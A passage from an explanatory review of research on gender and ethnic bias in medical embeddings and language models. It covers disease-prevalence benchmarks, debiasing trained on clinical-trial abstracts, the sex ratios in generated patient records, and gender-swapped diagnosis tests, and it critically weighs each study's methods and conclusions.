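Among words connected with mental disorders, those for addictions, such as "nicotine", "cannabis" and "gambling", persistently leaned male, while "anorexia" and "dysmorphic" (from body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined flaws in one's appearance) persistently leaned female. Rios and colleagues conclude that many conditions are as biased today as they were 60 years ago. But if addiction has always been more common in men, an accurate embedding should show a male lean in every decade. The study compares the leanings across decades but doesn't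 compare them with how common each condition was in men and women, so it can't distinguish a lasting stereotype from a lasting difference in health.

"Hysteria" was among the ten disorder words most closely associated with women in the 2010s, long after doctors had largely abandoned the diagnosis. Researchers may still associate it with women, or they may be writing about how earlier doctors misused it. Both kinds of article put "hysteria" near words for women, so the embedding can't be used to tell them apart.

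### Testing models on what they should know

*Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models* tests for bias with three pairs of disease lists, grouped by how much prevalence differs between the sexes. In the first pair, each disease is at least 99 times as common in one sex as in the other, as with prostate and ovarian cancer. In the second, the ratio is at least 3 to 1. The third contains conditions such as meningitis, with a ratio of at most 1.25 to 1. A model that reflects actual prevalence should associate gender with the diseases in the first two pairs but not with those in the third.

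The study uses a version of WEAT called SD-WEAT, which can handle more than two groups. SD-WEAT puts the words for all groups into one pool instead of comparing fixed lists of male and female words. It then randomly draws two sets of two words from the pool and calculates WEAT's effect size. It does this 100 times and reports the standard deviation of the results. If the diseases differ by gender, drawing "man" and "his" against "woman" and "her" gives a large effect in one direction, the opposite draw gives a large effect in the other, and mixed draws fall in between, so the standard deviation is high. The same procedure works for a pool of words for Black, Hispanic and White people.

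The table shows the scores for the gender lists, with an asterisk where p is below 0.05.

| Model | Training text | At least 99:1 | At least 3:1 | At most 1.25:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | General | 0.900* | 0.833* | 0.553 |
| BERT | General | 0.537 | 0.555* | 0.938 |
| GPT-2 | General | 0.449* | 0.248 | 0.588 |
| BioBERT | General and biomedical | 0.727* | 0.608* | 0.558 |
| BioGPT | Biomedical | 0.912* | 0.596* | 0.447* |

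The study concludes that models trained on biomedical text capture sex and ethnic differences in disease better than general models do, and it treats this as a sign of accuracy. BioBERT fits this conclusion well. Its scores were significant on both lists of sex-linked diseases but not on the neutral list, and it showed the expected pattern on two tests of diseases linked to ethnicity. BioGPT fits less well, because its score on the neutral list was significant and neither of its ethnicity scores was.

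GloVe, the only static embedding in the table, also outscored BioBERT on both sex-linked lists, so biomedical training has a clear advantage only among the transformers. Random draws produce some spread even when gender plays no part, so a high score is not necessarily evidence of a gender link. BERT's 0.938 on the neutral list is the highest score in the table but is not significant, while BioGPT's 0.447 is. The scores are standard deviations, which have no sign, so a model that linked prostate cancer to women would score as well as one that linked it to men.

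### Correcting for trials that left women out

A model can also learn too little about one sex because researchers have studied that sex less. For decades, clinical trials excluded many women, partly because researchers were unsure how the menstrual cycle would affect the results. Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024), in *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*, link this exclusion to women's higher rate of adverse drug reactions. In 1993, the US drug regulator required trials to include women. The shortfall has narrowed since then but not closed. On one measure of enrolment, it fell from 0.11 before 1993 to 0.05 in 2014–2018.

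Agmon and colleagues tried to make a model represent older clinical trials more like newer ones, which included more women. They trained a very small BERT on abstracts of trials from 2010 to 2018. As in *Hurtful Words*, they trained BERT to make a second network's predictions less accurate, but this network predicted an abstract's period (2010–2013 or 2016–2018) instead of a patient's gender. They also kept BERT's vectors close to those of an ordinary model, because otherwise BERT could have made the periods indistinguishable by giving every abstract the same vector.

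They then used the vectors to make two predictions about hospital patients in MIMIC-III. The first was whether a patient would return to intensive care or die within 30 days. Its score is the chance that the program ranks a patient who did so above one who didn't, and guessing would score 0.5. The second was how many days a patient would stay, scored by error, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Patients | Ordinary medical BERT | Corrected BERT |
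|---|---|---|---|
| Return to intensive care (score) | Women | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Return to intensive care (score) | Men | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Length of stay (error in days) | Women | 4.62 | 4.56 |
| Length of stay (error in days) | Men | 4.60 | 4.54 |

The correction helped men as much as women. On both predictions, the gap between them was 0.02 before and after the correction, although Agmon and colleagues write that their model lowered the gender gaps. The benefit may have come more from newer medical knowledge in general than from women's inclusion. It was also small, at 0.06 days, or less than an hour and a half.

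Agmon and colleagues' comparison with ordinary debiasing tests more directly whether gender is useful information. They took the ordinary medical BERT and repeatedly removed the directions that distinguished feminine from masculine medical terms, which made both predictions worse. They conclude that removing gender is the wrong way to debias a medical model, because gender has clinical value. This is plausible, but the procedure ran for 35 rounds on vectors of only 128 numbers, so it probably removed other useful information too.

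### Whether large language models exaggerate real differences

Huang and colleagues asked each of seven open models to write 1,000 patient records for each of 20 diseases. They compared the share of each sex in these records with US figures. The table shows the largest model from each of three families. Its percentages come from the study's published figures but leave out records that did not state a sex.

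| Disease | Women in reality | Qwen-14B | Llama 2 13B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lupus | 89.3% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple sclerosis | 75.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 78.3% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 74.1% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Major depression | 63.3% | 99.4% | 91.3% | 45.5% |
| Huntington disease | 50.0% | 24.4% | 7.8% | 20.1% |
| Hypertension | 47.8% | 1.7% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Colon cancer | 42.9% | 0% | 0.8% | 2.9% |
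| HIV | 18.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4.2% |

These models made two different errors. They exaggerated real differences, so that when three in four patients with a disease are female, the models made almost all of them female. They also made most patients male for diseases that affect the sexes about equally, such as Huntington disease and hypertension. Since there is no real difference to exaggerate in those diseases, the second error looks more like the general preference for men that Bartl and colleagues found for balanced occupations. *Assessing large language model performance related to aging in genetic conditions* found a similar male surplus in invented patients with genetic diseases, even after the researchers excluded conditions that mainly affect one sex.

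Leaving out records with no stated sex changes Llama 2's result for HIV. Huang and colleagues included these records, which made up 20.8% of the total. Men then accounted for 78.9% of the total, close to the real share of 81.1%, but nearly every patient whose sex was stated was male.

The models in this study were already old when it appeared, but OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o made similar errors. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* (Krieger, Hameed and colleagues, 2025), each model wrote 15,000 cases covering 15 heart and circulatory conditions. GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of the conditions, by 30 percentage points on average. GPT-4o overrepresented men in 11, by 19 points on average, and women in the other four.

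Part of such an exaggeration can come from how a program chooses words. Models have a setting called *temperature*, and any value below 1 makes likely words even likelier. If a model decides a patient's sex with one word, the odds it uses are

odds used = (odds learned)^(1/temperature)

Krieger and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7. About 61% of heart attack patients are men, or odds of 1.56. At that temperature, a model that had learned these odds exactly would raise them to about 1.9 and make 65% of its patients men. GPT-4o made 93% of them men, so temperature explains very little of the difference.

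A better defence of the models is that each prompt asked for one patient, and a typical heart attack patient is a man. A textbook author who needed a single example might also choose a man. This choice becomes a problem when a teacher or developer collects thousands of these cases and uses them as if they represented real patients.

Models may keep differences in proportion when the prompt states the patient's sex. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) asked four inexpensive models to answer a depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, as people from different groups would. In a national US survey, men average 2.50 and women 3.44. The models averaged 6.57 for men and 7.41 for women, about 4 points too high for both, so the gap between the sexes changed only from 0.94 to 0.84. Each simulated average is uncertain by about half a point, so the true simulated gap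 could be smaller or larger than the survey's, but there is no sign of the extreme exaggeration found in invented patient records. The survey is a better baseline than diagnoses because respondents answer the same questions whether or not they have seen a doctor.

Ahsan and colleagues found signs that medical knowledge and occupational stereotypes share an internal signal in OLMo, an open model. They recorded part of the model's activity as it processed the word "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer. When they amplified this activity and inserted it while OLMo was writing about patients with other diseases, the model described the patients as men. They also tried the signal on 26 sentences such as "The nurse was fired because", which OLMo had continued with "she" or "her", and 25 of them switched to male pronouns. This suggests that deleting the signal to remove a stereotype about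 nurses could also damage the model's knowledge of prostate cancer, though it doesn't prove that the two kinds of association have the same source.

### Changing only the patient's gender

Researchers also test models by changing a patient's gender and leaving the rest of the case unchanged. A model passes if its answer stays the same, a standard known as *counterfactual fairness*. This standard again assumes that gender should not affect the answer, which is not always true of a diagnosis.

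Suppose that 4% of men and 1% of women who come to a clinic have a certain disease, and that the findings in a patient's notes are 50 times as likely in someone who has it as in someone who doesn't. The probability of disease is

(prevalence × 50) / (prevalence × 50 + 1 − prevalence)

This gives 68% for a man and 34% for a woman with the same notes. A doctor who gave both patients the same probability would be wrong about at least one of them. The calculation assumes that the findings are equally informative in both sexes, which may not be true if researchers have mostly studied men.

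In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders judged that the answers to 91% of paired questions should not depend on the patient's identity, so a difference could be right in a minority of cases. Asking a model to pick out those cases may not work. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B's answers about whether a patient's gender was relevant changed when the researchers told it to answer as a man or as a woman, while GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent.

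Krieger and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 50 real hospital notes about heart and circulatory disease. They made a male and a female version of each note, asked for the ten most likely diagnoses 100 times per version, and recorded where the patient's actual diagnosis ranked. The rank differed significantly between the two versions for 11 notes. The correct diagnosis ranked lower for the woman in eight and higher in three. If gender had no consistent effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time, so the sample is too small to show that women are generally at a disadvantage.

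The largest difference was for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. It ranked 6.2 on average for the man and 9.1 for the woman. The condition is several times as common in men, so some difference may be justified. Most of the other differences were much smaller. Coronary artery disease, for example, ranked 3.03 for men and 3.06 for women, a difference that could hardly affect anyone's care.

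GPT-4o also ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the woman in four of the 11 notes. This could count as accurate, since doctors diagnose anxiety more often in women. But Krieger and colleagues point out that doctors have a record of mistaking women's heart symptoms for anxiety. A model that learned from their diagnoses could make the same mistake.

To avoid the problem of prevalence, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, wrote 50 cases in which sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. They asked four models for the five most likely diagnoses, ten times for each sex, and combined the answers into one list per sex. At a medium temperature, between 58% and 78% of the paired lists differed by at least one diagnosis, depending on the model. However, the study doesn't report a comparison between two sets of answers for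 the same sex, so it doesn't show how many of these differences are random. Some probably are, because the lists differed more at higher temperatures.

When the cases gave no sex and the models had to choose one, all four chose "female" for every psychiatry case and "male" for every cardiology case. This does not necessarily show that the models exaggerate the link, because someone who knows that 55% of patients are women will be right most often by always guessing "female". When allowed to abstain, ChatGPT always did, and the other models did in 58% to 84% of cases.

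McCalla and colleagues ran a larger test with ten versions of models from five companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Their cases described possible anorexia, which clinicians tend to overlook in men. When the symptoms were clear, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whatever the patient's gender. When the symptoms were ambiguous, they diagnosed it in 29.8% of men and 17.5% of women. The clinical stereotype favors diagnosing women, so the models can't simply have reproduced it.

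The results differed widely between ethnic groups, which the averages don't show. Among Latino patients, the models diagnosed anorexia in 13.8% of women and 1% of men. They diagnosed depression in about half of the white men, but never in a white woman in 720 attempts. Such complete agreement among ten models is surprising, so other researchers should repeat the test with new cases before relying on the result.
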